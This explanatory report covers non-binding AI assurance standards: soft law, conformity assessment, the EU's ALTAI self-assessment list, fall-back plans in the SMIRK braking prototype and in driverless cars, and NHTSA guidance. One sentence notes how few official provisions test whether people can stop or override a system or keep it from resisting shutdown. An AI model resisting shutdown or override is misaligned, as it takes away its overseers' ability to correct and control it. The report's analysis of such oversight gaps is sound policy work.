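# Non-binding AI assurance standards: how they are tested and enforced

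## What makes an AI standard binding, and what it means to test one

An AI standard is a document that sets out what an AI system should do, or how the organisation that builds or runs it should work. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes standards in general as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. The best-known standards bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), all of them voluntary organisations. Governments and companies write similar documents under names such as frameworks, codes of practice or guidelines.

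A standard is non-binding when no law obliges anyone to follow it. Non-binding standards are a form of soft law, meaning norms that state what people or firms should do but that no government directly enforces. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) also counts codes of conduct, statements of principle and certification programmes as soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defended soft law as a second-best solution because an organisation can adopt it quickly, revise it as the technology changes and apply it across borders. He acknowledged that only careful firms comply, that the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that a company can use a code to look as if it is dealing with a problem.

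Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an AI system or its maker meets stated requirements. How easy that is depends on how the standard states those requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a water pipe. A performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. For AI software that looks for tumours in scans, a performance standard might cap the share of tumours it misses, while a design standard might prescribe its training data. Management system standards instead cover how an organisation runs itself, so a certificate under one of them is about the company and provides little evidence about any single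 product.

### How a voluntary text acquires legal force

A legislature may write the content of a voluntary text into law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the transparency and accountability requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. The Act is binding, though the guidelines stayed voluntary. A statute can also attach consequences to a voluntary text without adopting its content. Panahi and de Bittencourt Siqueira (2024), in *Soft law, hardcore?*, find this in the EU's Digital Services Act, a binding regulation that provides for soft-law instruments and contains rules for enforcing them. A law may also give a standard a weaker legal effect, either by accepting compliance as a defence, as US state law has done for a NIST risk framework, or by presuming that whoever follows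 certain standards meets the legal requirements they cover, as EU law does.

Official support for a standard does not, by itself, oblige developers to follow it. One example is a 2018 California measure "expressing support" for the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 principles from a 2017 conference. Marchant saw the measure as a possible first step towards law.

A contract can make an AI standard binding where legislation has not. A company can demand certification from its suppliers, and a government can write a standard into its tenders. *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) explored the government route through the text of soft-law programmes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks,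 in places that host no maker of the most capable ones. It includes a recent example from Japan, whose 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets, with one verification before release and another after any major model update. The requirements are mandatory in form, but they do not bind a firm that never sells to the Japanese government. Rights under a contract also belong to the parties, so a member of the public harmed by the system usually cannot sue on the buyer's contract.

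That person may still sue for negligence, and a court must then decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. The court can compare the defendant's conduct with a published standard. Marchant argued that failure to follow a voluntary standard, especially one from a body as well known as IEEE, could be evidence of carelessness in a US product liability or injury case. That evidence would not be conclusive, and it would matter only after the harm had occurred.

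The remaining legal route relies on companies' advertising and public promises. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and Marchant thinks this power covers a company that publicly commits to a code and then ignores it. Because the offence is the false claim, a firm that promises nothing does not face this risk, and in practice neither does a firm whose promise is too vague to break.

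Firms face plenty of pressure from outside the law. Some insurers made risk management a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology companies. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* (Carnegie Council, 2021) cites the leading stem-cell research journals, which publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed research standards. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In a 2021 interview with Carnegie Council, Marchant's colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez said that firms follow soft law when they expect hard law to come if they do not, when they hope to keep hard law away, or when compliance benefits them directly. The US video game industry, for example, created its own rating system to avoid labels that Congress would have mandated. Where none of these incentives is present,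 Gutierrez said, firms do not carry out soft law programmes.

### Risk-based requirements and fall-back plans

A risk-based requirement becomes stricter as the potential harm becomes more severe or more likely. Suppose a hospital scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a risk score. Its letter-sorting software often misfiles a letter, which causes a day's delay, so it scores 1 for severity and 4 for likelihood, giving a risk of 4. Its insulin-dosing software seldom errs, but an error can kill, so it scores 5 for severity and 2 for likelihood, giving a risk of 10. A standard might require an internal check for scores below 6 and an independent test for scores of 6 or more. But a fatal error with a likelihood of 1 would score only 5, the same as a trivial fault that happens every day, and would not trigger the independent test. A standard that multiplies scores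 therefore needs a separate rule for the most severe harms.

A fall-back plan covers what a system or its operator does when the AI fails. It has four parts: a trigger, a safe state, someone or something that acts, and a test that the plan works. For an insulin pump that takes its doses from an AI model, the trigger might be ten minutes without a reading from the glucose sensor, and the safe state might be a fixed dose that a doctor chose beforehand. The plan has to specify a safe state because turning the pump off, though easier to engineer, would also harm the patient by cutting off their insulin. A simple controller, separate from the model, switches to the fixed dose and sounds an alarm. To test the plan, engineers disconnect the sensor during trials and time the switch.

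Official texts on general-purpose AI rarely include tests of this sort. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions that call for some evaluation or verification. Only four include tests of whether people can stop or override a system, or keep it from resisting shutdown. Three of these are in one 2026 framework for government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, and the other is in India's 2025 guidelines.

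### Testing the system and testing the standard

Testing a standard can mean two things. Usually it means that an assessor takes a system that meets the standard and tests its robustness, which is how well it keeps working when inputs are unusual, degraded or hostile. For the tumour software, the assessor would use scans from an unfamiliar machine, blurred scans, and scans altered to fool it. The result applies only to that software, because a rival product might meet the same standard and fail every one of those tests.

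To learn whether the standard itself holds up, one has to put many systems and several assessors through it. A basic check is whether two assessors who examine the same system reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can mislead here, because it looks high whenever nearly everyone passes. Say two assessors each pass 90 systems out of 100 and agree on 84. Had they handed out passes at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, counts only agreement beyond chance:

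(0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two assessors each failed ten systems, but only two of those systems were the same. A firm whose system was failed by only one assessor could get a different result by hiring the other.

Vague requirements make such disagreement likely. The great majority of the evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues read name a kind of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so two honest assessors would each have to invent a pass mark.

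Assessors may also agree perfectly when a standard leaves out something important. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for the electrical safety of coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. A pot with a sound cord would pass even if its heating element were dangerous. An AI standard that checks a chatbot's answers only in English has the same gap if half of the chatbot's users write in Spanish.

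It is hardest to establish whether firms that pass go on to have fewer accidents or wrongful decisions. Comparing certified with uncertified firms is not enough, because careful firms may be the ones that volunteer, as Marchant suspected, and they would have had fewer accidents anyway. Researchers can get better evidence by following the same firms before and after they adopt the standard, or by comparing firms that narrowly passed with firms that narrowly failed. Surveys of rules cannot show whether outcomes improve. Schwab and colleagues point out that they coded what the instruments require and did not observe what happens in practice.

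### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Carnahan and Phelps describe it as beginning with evidence gathered by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether the requirements are met and, if they are, issues a formal statement saying so. A test report alone is not such a statement. Many schemes add surveillance, which means repeating some checks at intervals to keep the statement valid. Surveillance matters a good deal for AI because a maker may replace the underlying model a week after the assessor signs.

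The maker can assess its own product against a standard and publish a supplier's declaration of conformity. A customer can test what it buys, but does not issue certificates under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) scheme. An independent body handles certification, stating in writing that the requirements are met. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, though people associate its name with such certificates.

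Independence has a fairly narrow meaning here. ANSI counts a laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the object's supplier and no interest in the object as a user. The laboratory may still work for the supplier. The US National Academies describe independent testing as a service to the manufacturer, sometimes provided because a customer or regulator insists on it. A laboratory whose clients fail its tests too often may lose them to a more lenient one.

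Accreditation is meant to address that worry. An accreditation body examines the laboratory or certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. The chain of checking ends with accreditation bodies attesting to their own compliance with the ISO/IEC standard that governs them, although staff from similar bodies may also assess one another. Accreditation also doesn't fix a poor standard, so a competent and impartial assessor applying the coffee-pot standard will correctly certify a pot that gives people electric shocks.

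Carnahan and Phelps say that supplier's declarations are generally used where the consequences of failure are low, where sellers of non-conforming products face suitable penalties, or where such products can be removed from the market. ANSI recommends independent testing where the risks of non-compliance are high. AI rules do not follow this pattern closely. Of the 136 provisions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a text offers a choice. Only six are in binding law. Some of the 90 may concern minor risks, as the count does not sort them by severity. But a developer that checks its own powerful model under a text with no penalties and no recall meets none of Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for self-declaration.

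Guidance on how to assess AI is still being written. *International Standards on AI*, from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, lists a draft ISO/IEC standard on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which is open for comment until 3 November 2026. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions have public bodies that test AI models, but only the EU's has the power to act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit.

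### How many voluntary programmes have a way to carry them out

The largest attempt to count AI soft law comes from Marchant and Gutierrez's group at Arizona State University. They searched worldwide for soft law programmes on the governance or management of AI that had appeared by 31 December 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, the project's own summary, reports that they found 634, which they described with 14 variables and labelled with 93 themes and sub-themes. Of these, 344 were recommendations and strategies, 158 were statements of principle, only 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or other voluntary programmes. Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the public sector created 36 percent of the programmes, so industry plays a smaller part in soft law than its critics suppose.

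The team also looked for a publicly disclosed mechanism for implementing or enforcing each programme, and found one for 31 percent of them. That may be an undercount, because Gutierrez told Carnegie Council that some programmes may have had unpublished mechanisms and that the search concentrated on English-language material. The figure may also overstate enforcement, because the team set a low bar. Besides outside verification, it counted staff training and the appointment of an internal "champion", either of which a company can arrange without letting an outsider see anything.

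These numbers describe the field before 2020, and the newer inventories don't update the two-thirds figure because they count other things. The *AI Standards Exchange Database*, run by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, holds more than 870 AI standards and related publications, some still in development. Price (2025), in *Research Tools*, put the same database at more than 700 in July 2025. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an archive of over 1,000 documents that mixes laws with standards. Schwab and colleagues come closest to the Arizona State question because they record legal force. As of 30 July 2026, they had 101 instruments, with 22 percent of the provisions in binding law. But they cover only general-purpose AI and leave out voluntary industry commitments, which Arizona State included.

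### Five questions for any AI standard

A count of programmes shows how common a mechanism is, and only a close look at a single standard shows whether it works. Five questions guide that look:

1. What does the standard require, and do its demands grow with the risk?
2. What fall-back plan does it call for, and are all four parts there?
3. How do people test it, and do they test only the systems or also the standard?
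4. Who checks: the maker, a customer, or an independent body with accreditation?
5. What follows a breach, and who has the power to impose it?

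## The European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, or ALTAI, is a questionnaire that an organisation answers about its own AI system. A group of experts wrote it for the European Commission between 2018 and 2020, and no law requires anyone to use it. Its questions include whether developers have a fall-back plan and whether they have tested it.

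The Commission created the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and chose 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, many of which contradicted one another. Respondents, like the members, disagreed about whether the text should discuss artificial general intelligence. Some found the draft too negative about AI, while others found it too optimistic.

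The group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and meets seven requirements. These cover human control, robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, openness about how the system works, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability for results. The last chapter of the guidelines turned each requirement into questions for developers. Smuha explains that the group wanted more than another list of principles, because following voluntary guidelines could easily become an "empty PR-exercise".

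After a pilot, the group revised the questions and published *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020. It recommends that a mixed team fill in the list, with developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. The team may skip questions that do not apply and add its own. A web version draws a diagram of the system's scores on the seven requirements and generates recommendations.

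### What the list asks about risk and failure

The questions under "General Safety" begin with whether developers defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each specific use of the system. A company that sells one image model both for sorting holiday photos and for finding tumours would therefore rate the risks of each use separately. Developers should also set "safety criticality levels" for the possible consequences of faults or misuse, for example by separating faults that could injure someone from those that could not. Another question is whether they matched their reliability testing to how much depends on the system behaving stably.

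That last question comes closest to a risk-based requirement, but the list does not tie specific tests to specific levels. Its glossary gives a general rule that systems need more testing and stricter governance when people can oversee them less, but it does not specify how much more. Risk does not affect the scoring at all. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that ALTAI measures software for allocating aeroplane seats against the same standard as an AI flight-control system, although the seating software needs far less governance.

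Another question covers fault tolerance, which can be provided by a duplicate system or a parallel one that may or may not use AI. The glossary defines fault tolerance as the ability to keep operating properly when some components fail. A fall-back to a safe state is different because it may stop the system. A second copy of the same model helps if a computer crashes, but both copies will probably misread the same confusing image. A conventional backup, such as a simple rule that reacts to any nearby object detected by radar, is less likely to make the same error.

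The question about fall-back plans comes under a separate heading, together with reliability and reproducibility. Developers have to state whether they defined "tested failsafe fallback plans" for errors "of whatever origin", and whether they set up governance procedures to trigger them. They also have to state whether they have a proper procedure for outputs with a low confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Such a procedure helps only when the score is low, so it would not start if a model mistook a pedestrian for a lamp post with 99% confidence.

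The wording had changed since the pilot. An online ethics guide, *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, reproduces the 2019 questions on fall-back plans and general safety, which then shared one heading. Set against the four parts of a fall-back plan, the two versions compare as follows:

| Part of the plan | 2019 pilot list | 2020 final list |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds, and procedures to trigger the plan | Procedures to trigger the plan, and a procedure for low-confidence outputs |
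| Safe state | None specified | "Failsafe", without a definition |
| Who or what acts | Two examples: a technical switch or a human operator | No example in the fall-back question; a duplicate or parallel system under fault tolerance |
| Test | Whether the developer tested the plan | Whether the plan is "tested" |

The final list improves on the pilot by adding the questions on duplicate systems and low confidence. It also covers errors from any source, whereas the pilot's main fall-back question concerned attacks and other unexpected situations. But it drops the word "thresholds", so a developer can answer yes even if its procedure leaves someone to judge when to intervene. It also drops questions about insurance and liability, and one that asked developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm and the number of people affected. Neither version includes a pass mark for the test.

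*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), from a more recent training project, restores the thresholds. It groups practical measures under ALTAI's seven requirements. One measure uses predefined thresholds to detect a specified failure and then interrupt the system or call in a human. This is much easier to check than a "governance procedure", because an assessor can feed in a value above the threshold and see whether the system responds as specified.

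### What the pilot tested

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. At the launch, AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reported that over 300 organisations had expressed interest. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* puts the final number of stakeholders at more than 350. Stakeholders could answer an online survey, share good practice on a Commission forum or volunteer for an interview. The High-Level Expert Group on AI reports fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical stakeholders.

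According to the European Commission, this feedback helped it understand how an organisation could put the list into practice and where the questions still needed tailoring to a particular context. The pilot therefore tested usability, since interviews and questionnaires can reveal that a question is confusing or that nobody in the company knows the answer, but cannot show whether the assessed systems became safer or whether two teams would score the same system alike.

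Prégent and Grinbaum's training sessions give some idea of how much teams might differ. Between April and October 2026 they ran eleven sessions for 432 participants, using a checklist built on ALTAI's seven requirements. Lawyers tended to start with privacy and discrimination. Many engineers started with robustness and safety, while policymakers and people from civil society often began with discrimination and well-being. Groups also filed the same problem under different requirements, and an issue that began under privacy might end up under well-being. Prégent and Grinbaum regard such disagreement as normal and useful for teaching, but it is less desirable in a tool that produces scores. Like the 2019 pilot, the sessions tested whether people could use the materials. They did not measure what participants learned, and Prégent and Grinbaum leave to future work whether the training leads to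 better-designed systems.

### A pedestrian-braking system

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) give an example of engineers taking the fall-back question seriously. They applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians, and imagined that a supplier, "Company X", was developing it for a car maker. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two more revised them with ethics in mind, and the four from industry checked the result.

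SMIRK uses radar to detect objects in the car's path. When the time to a collision falls below four seconds, it sends a camera image to a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians, and if the network finds one, the car brakes. A monitor, which the team calls a "safety cage", checks whether the image resembles those the network was trained on. It combines a trained anomaly detector with simple rules, such as whether the scene breaks the laws of physics. If the monitor rejects the image as too unusual, SMIRK ignores the network's output and signals the driver to take over.

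This answered two of ALTAI's questions. The monitor is the procedure for low-confidence outputs, and the handover to the driver is the fall-back plan. For testing the plan, Borg and colleagues refer to a separate safety certification. They expect Company X to certify SMIRK under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, and ISO 21448, which supplements it for systems that rely on machine learning. This certification would also cover the other general safety questions. ISO 26262 is also more specific about risk than ALTAI because it combines the severity of a hazard, the probability of exposure to it and the driver's ability to control the situation.

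The team tested how well ALTAI fits car engineering. They did not test the handover, because Company X was fictional and SMIRK was still in development. Leaving the trials to a specialised standard is reasonable in an industry that has one, and Company X would use outside auditors for its ISO 26262 certification. A developer of recruitment software may have no comparable certificate, and would then have to decide alone what counts as "tested".

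It is doubtful whether the handover counts as reaching a safe state, because the car keeps moving towards the pedestrian until the driver brakes. At 50 km/h a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds. If it can brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 42 metres, or three seconds, for the monitor to reject the image, the warning to reach the driver and the driver to hit the brake. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is only two seconds away, one second remains.

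The best reply is that SMIRK only assists the driver, who must supervise it at all times because it is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale of automation. Borg and colleagues hold that the driver remains ultimately responsible. On this view, when the monitor rejects an image, the driver loses some help but faces no new danger, because the task is the same as in a car without SMIRK. Braking by default would not obviously be safer. The team's hazard analysis found that the main danger was braking for a pedestrian who was not there, because the car behind might hit the braking car.

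The reply holds only if the driver is watching the road. Someone who has used SMIRK for a year without incident may watch less closely, and a car with a failed SMIRK would then be more dangerous than a car that never had one. Borg and colleagues recognise the problem of over-reliance and suggest a dashboard light to show whether SMIRK is ready to intervene. The light would do little for a driver who is looking at a phone, and they leave the decision to include it to the car maker.

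The study is also somewhat unclear about what the monitor is for, describing it in one place as protection against missed pedestrians and in another as a way to reduce false alarms. Rejecting an image directly achieves only the second. If the rejected image does show a pedestrian, the car will not brake, and avoiding a collision depends on the driver.

None of this reasoning applies to driverless cars, which have to reach a safe stop without a driver. Stopping can also be the wrong thing to do, as in one of Prégent and Grinbaum's exercises, where a fictional self-driving taxi stops outside a hospital and blocks an ambulance for two minutes until a remote operator moves it.

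Borg and colleagues concluded that ALTAI was largely applicable to driver assistance, although they set aside all the questions on society and the environment as too broad for a single supplier. They recommended separate versions for a system's concept, development and operation, questions adapted to each industry, and a clearer structure with less repetition. They also wanted the safety questions to refer explicitly to existing standards. Of these changes, industry-specific questions would help most with fall-back plans, because a safe state for a braking system has little in common with one for a credit-scoring model.

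### What it takes to show that a fall-back works

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a fall-back like SMIRK's could achieve. Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 uses, the monitor catches 90% of the failures, and the handover works in 95% of the cases that the monitor catches. In 1,000 uses, the expected number of failures that get through is:

- failures that the monitor misses: 1 × 0.10 = 0.100
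- failures that the monitor catches but the handover does not resolve: 1 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045
- total: 0.145

The fall-back reduces the failure rate from one in 1,000 uses to about one in 6,900. The monitor did not detect more than two thirds of the remaining failures. Even a perfect handover would leave 0.1 failures per 1,000 uses, while a monitor that caught 99% of failures would cut the total to about 0.06 with the handover unchanged. A developer who tests only the handover therefore misses the larger source of failures. The handover's 95% success rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. If the handover worked only half the time when a collision was seconds away, the total for those cases would be 0.55 per 1,000, and the fall-back would prevent fewer than half of the failures.

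The developer must also show that the 95% is real. Suppose the handover actually fails 5% of the time. The chance that it succeeds in *n* independent trials in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the developer needs enough trials to bring this chance under 0.05:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Showing with 95% confidence that the handover fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 trials without a failure, or 93 if the developer plans for one failure. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. A single successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, but a developer who has tried the handover once could still truthfully tick the box for a "tested" plan.

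Waiting for 59 real failures is not practical. With these numbers the monitor catches 0.9 failures in every 1,000 uses, so catching 59 would take about 65,600 uses and put the public at risk. Engineers have to provoke the failures in a simulator or on a test track, under conditions that resemble real use. Fifty-nine runs with one engineer who knows the warning is coming would reveal very little about how ordinary drivers respond.

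### Scores that developers give themselves

Many users of ALTAI do far less testing than this. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (Vivel-Couso, Vila-Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes AgeX, a system that explains in words how a neural network estimated a patient's age from a dental X-ray. Courts and migration authorities use such estimates to decide whether someone is legally a child. Its developers assessed AgeX with ALTAI and gave it an average score of 4.40 out of 5.

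Human agency and oversight received the lowest mark, 3.66. The team replied that AgeX only assists dentists and makes no decisions itself, and added a disclaimer to the software affirming respect for human autonomy. Societal and environmental well-being received the second-lowest mark, 3.75. The team judged the environmental effect negligible and noted that training for users needed more thought. They made no changes under the other five requirements, reasoning that AgeX is a research prototype.

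A disclaimer may be proportionate for a prototype, but it does not give the dentist any new way to catch a wrong estimate. AgeX already calculates how uncertain the network is about each tooth, so the team could, for instance, have required a dentist to measure the teeth by hand whenever the uncertainty passed a set limit. They could then have tested this fall-back plan.

The web tool does not necessarily push its users in that direction. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports that a factory system had lower scores on the same two requirements as AgeX, but that the tool produced no recommendations for either. The design of the questionnaire may explain this. According to *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions from the Insight Centre, the Irish research centre that built the tool, users rate their own compliance in one set of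 questions, while the recommendations depend on their answers to another. A team can therefore give itself a low mark without receiving advice on how to raise it. Radclyffe and colleagues add that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the final scores.

Their broader objection is that an organisation using ALTAI assesses itself, which auditors in other fields do not allow. They want independent auditors and a way to compare a company with its peers. They also criticise how ALTAI handles fundamental rights. It recommends a separate assessment of the system's effect on those rights beforehand, but failing or skipping that assessment does not lower the ALTAI score.

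Some papers also criticize the form of the questions. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) object that most of them need only a yes or no and come with little guidance. They propose that developers gather evidence for each ethical claim and have experts or regulators check it. In medicine, *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* likewise argues that a yes or no is not enough and that designers should justify each safeguard they chose. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements with documents that a hospital could demand, including stress-test reports, predefined fail-safe rules and a clinical routine for when the AI is unavailable or its output is uncertain. Outsiders can inspect such documents, and a hospital could require them in a purchase contract.

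Defenders of ALTAI can reply that the High-Level Expert Group on AI never meant it as an examination. The group wrote that the questions should encourage "thoughtful reflection" and lead to appropriate action, and expressly declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Self-assessment is also cheap, and a small company that cannot afford an auditor may learn from the list that it has no plan for low-confidence outputs. Prégent and Grinbaum use their own checklist similarly, to help people who do not know where to begin, and they have groups debate the answers so that nobody treats a completed form as proof. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, found the tool reliable and easy to use.

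This is a good argument for asking the questions but a weaker one for scoring the answers. A team can reflect without giving itself a mark out of 5, and once that mark exists, it can be reported as a result. The summary of the AgeX study gives the team's own score of 4.40 right after the 4.77 that seven dental experts gave its explanations, though only the experts' score came from outside the team. The claim that reflection leads to safer systems is plausible, and in AgeX's case reflection led to a disclaimer, but the claim remains untested.

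Nobody checks an organisation's answers unless it invites someone to. ALTAI includes questions about whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether the developer has arranged an outside audit, but a developer may answer no to both. The web tool keeps the results confidential, so customers and regulators see only what the organisation chooses to publish. The European Commission states that neither the Guidelines nor the list creates legal obligations towards third parties. An organisation therefore faces no penalty under ALTAI for lacking a fall-back plan or for falsely claiming to have tested one, although a false public claim could still breach consumer law.

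The EU AI Act has not made the list binding. The Act's rules for high-risk systems mention backup and fail-safe plans, and its preamble refers to the 2019 Guidelines. But *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that recital 165 encourages providers to adopt further requirements based on the Guidelines and does not require them to.

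## Driverless cars and the fall-back to a safe stop

Unlike the SMIRK prototype, a driverless car has no one behind the wheel to handle a failure, so it has to bring itself to a safe stop. The main US federal guidance on this is voluntary. *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in September 2017, covers Levels 3 to 5 on the car industry's scale of automation. At Level 3, a driver must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as dry weather within one city, and at Level 5 it drives itself everywhere.

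The guidance has twelve elements: system safety, the conditions the car is designed for, detection of objects and events, fall-back, validation methods, the interface with people, cybersecurity, crash protection, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer training and compliance with traffic law. NHTSA asks developers to analyse hazards and link their design decisions to the risks they find. But it sets no risk levels, and it lets each developer choose its own methods because, in its view, no single standard yet exists for judging them.

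NHTSA's guidance covers all four parts of a fall-back plan. The trigger is a malfunction, a degraded system or a departure from the conditions the car is designed for. The safe state is a "minimal risk condition", which varies with the failure but may be a stop, preferably outside an active traffic lane. At Level 3 a driver may take over, but at higher levels the system must reach the safe state on its own. Developers should document how they test the fall-back, whether in simulation, on a track or on the road, and may run the tests themselves. The guidance is much more specific than ALTAI, but it also lacks a pass mark.

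The term "minimal risk condition" overstates how safe the stop must be. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk "need not be objectively 'minimal'".

In the element on behaviour after a crash, NHTSA suggests several ways to return the car to a safe state, depending on how severe the crash was. They include cutting the power that moves the car, which keeps it still, and driving it off the roadway. The guidance has no rule for choosing between these two, and this gap later proved important.

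### The published self-assessments

NHTSA invited companies to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment of how they address the twelve elements. For each element, a company states either that it considered the element during development or that the element does not apply. The company can leave out trade secrets and does not need the agency's approval. NHTSA estimates that an assessment takes 600 hours to write, or about fifteen weeks of one person's time.

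Companies were slow to respond. Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, complained in an early press release, *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*, that only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published a report, and likened that report to marketing. By February 2019 NHTSA could name twelve companies that had published one, including Ford, General Motors (GM) and Uber. In August 2026 the agency's index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, listed 26 companies and nine more whose links it had removed as inactive. Bosch, one of the twelve in 2019, was in neither group. Tesla was also absent, as was Cruise, the GM subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, although GM itself was on the list.

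Waymo (2020) has sections on reaching a safe stop and on behaviour after a crash. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) has a chapter on failing safe, which covers fault detection, redundancy and the minimal risk condition. But a company can describe its approach at length without publishing any test results, and NHTSA does not evaluate the assessments it receives. In 2019, after investigating a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments mandatory and evaluate them. The Board cannot regulate the industry itself.

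### How a driverless car reaches a safe stop

Before it can respond, the car must detect an internal fault, such as a dead sensor, or notice that it has left its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to work. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into flood water in April 2026. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over a robotaxi that had entered a flooded Texas road.

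The software then selects a manoeuvre that the car can still perform. Cruise described its own scheme in a 2022 safety report, which reappears in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). It ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states":

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
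| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under tighter limits and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The scheme sets lower requirements for a car that can do less. Pulling over takes working sensors, steering and a reliable map, while stopping in lane takes little more than brakes.

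Stopping in lane can itself be dangerous. NHTSA investigated Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised, and noted that both can increase the risk of a crash. Cruise eventually issued a recall over the problem. Stranded robotaxis also drew much public criticism when they blocked San Francisco streets in the summer of 2023.

After a collision the choice is harder, because someone may be under the car. Let *p* be the probability of that, *H* the harm from moving if it is true, and *B* the expected harm from blocking the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

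*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B* / *H*

Suppose, for illustration, that driving with a person trapped underneath is 500 times as harmful as blocking a lane in average conditions. The car should then move only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 0.2%. If it has just hit something that might be a pedestrian, and that probability is 10%, moving does 50 times as much expected harm as staying. Blocking a lane on a fast motorway is more harmful, so the threshold there is higher. A shorter stop does less harm, so a car that can reach a remote operator within seconds has little reason to decide without one.

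During the manoeuvre, the car has to keep checking that it can still steer and brake as planned. Cruise gave its cars a secondary driving system in case the main one partly failed. Once the car has stopped, it or a remote operator has to confirm that the stop is safe, because the car may be standing on a railway crossing or on somebody's leg. Koopman says that before the car moves at all after a crash, the system must at least know where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath.

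### The crash of 2 October 2023

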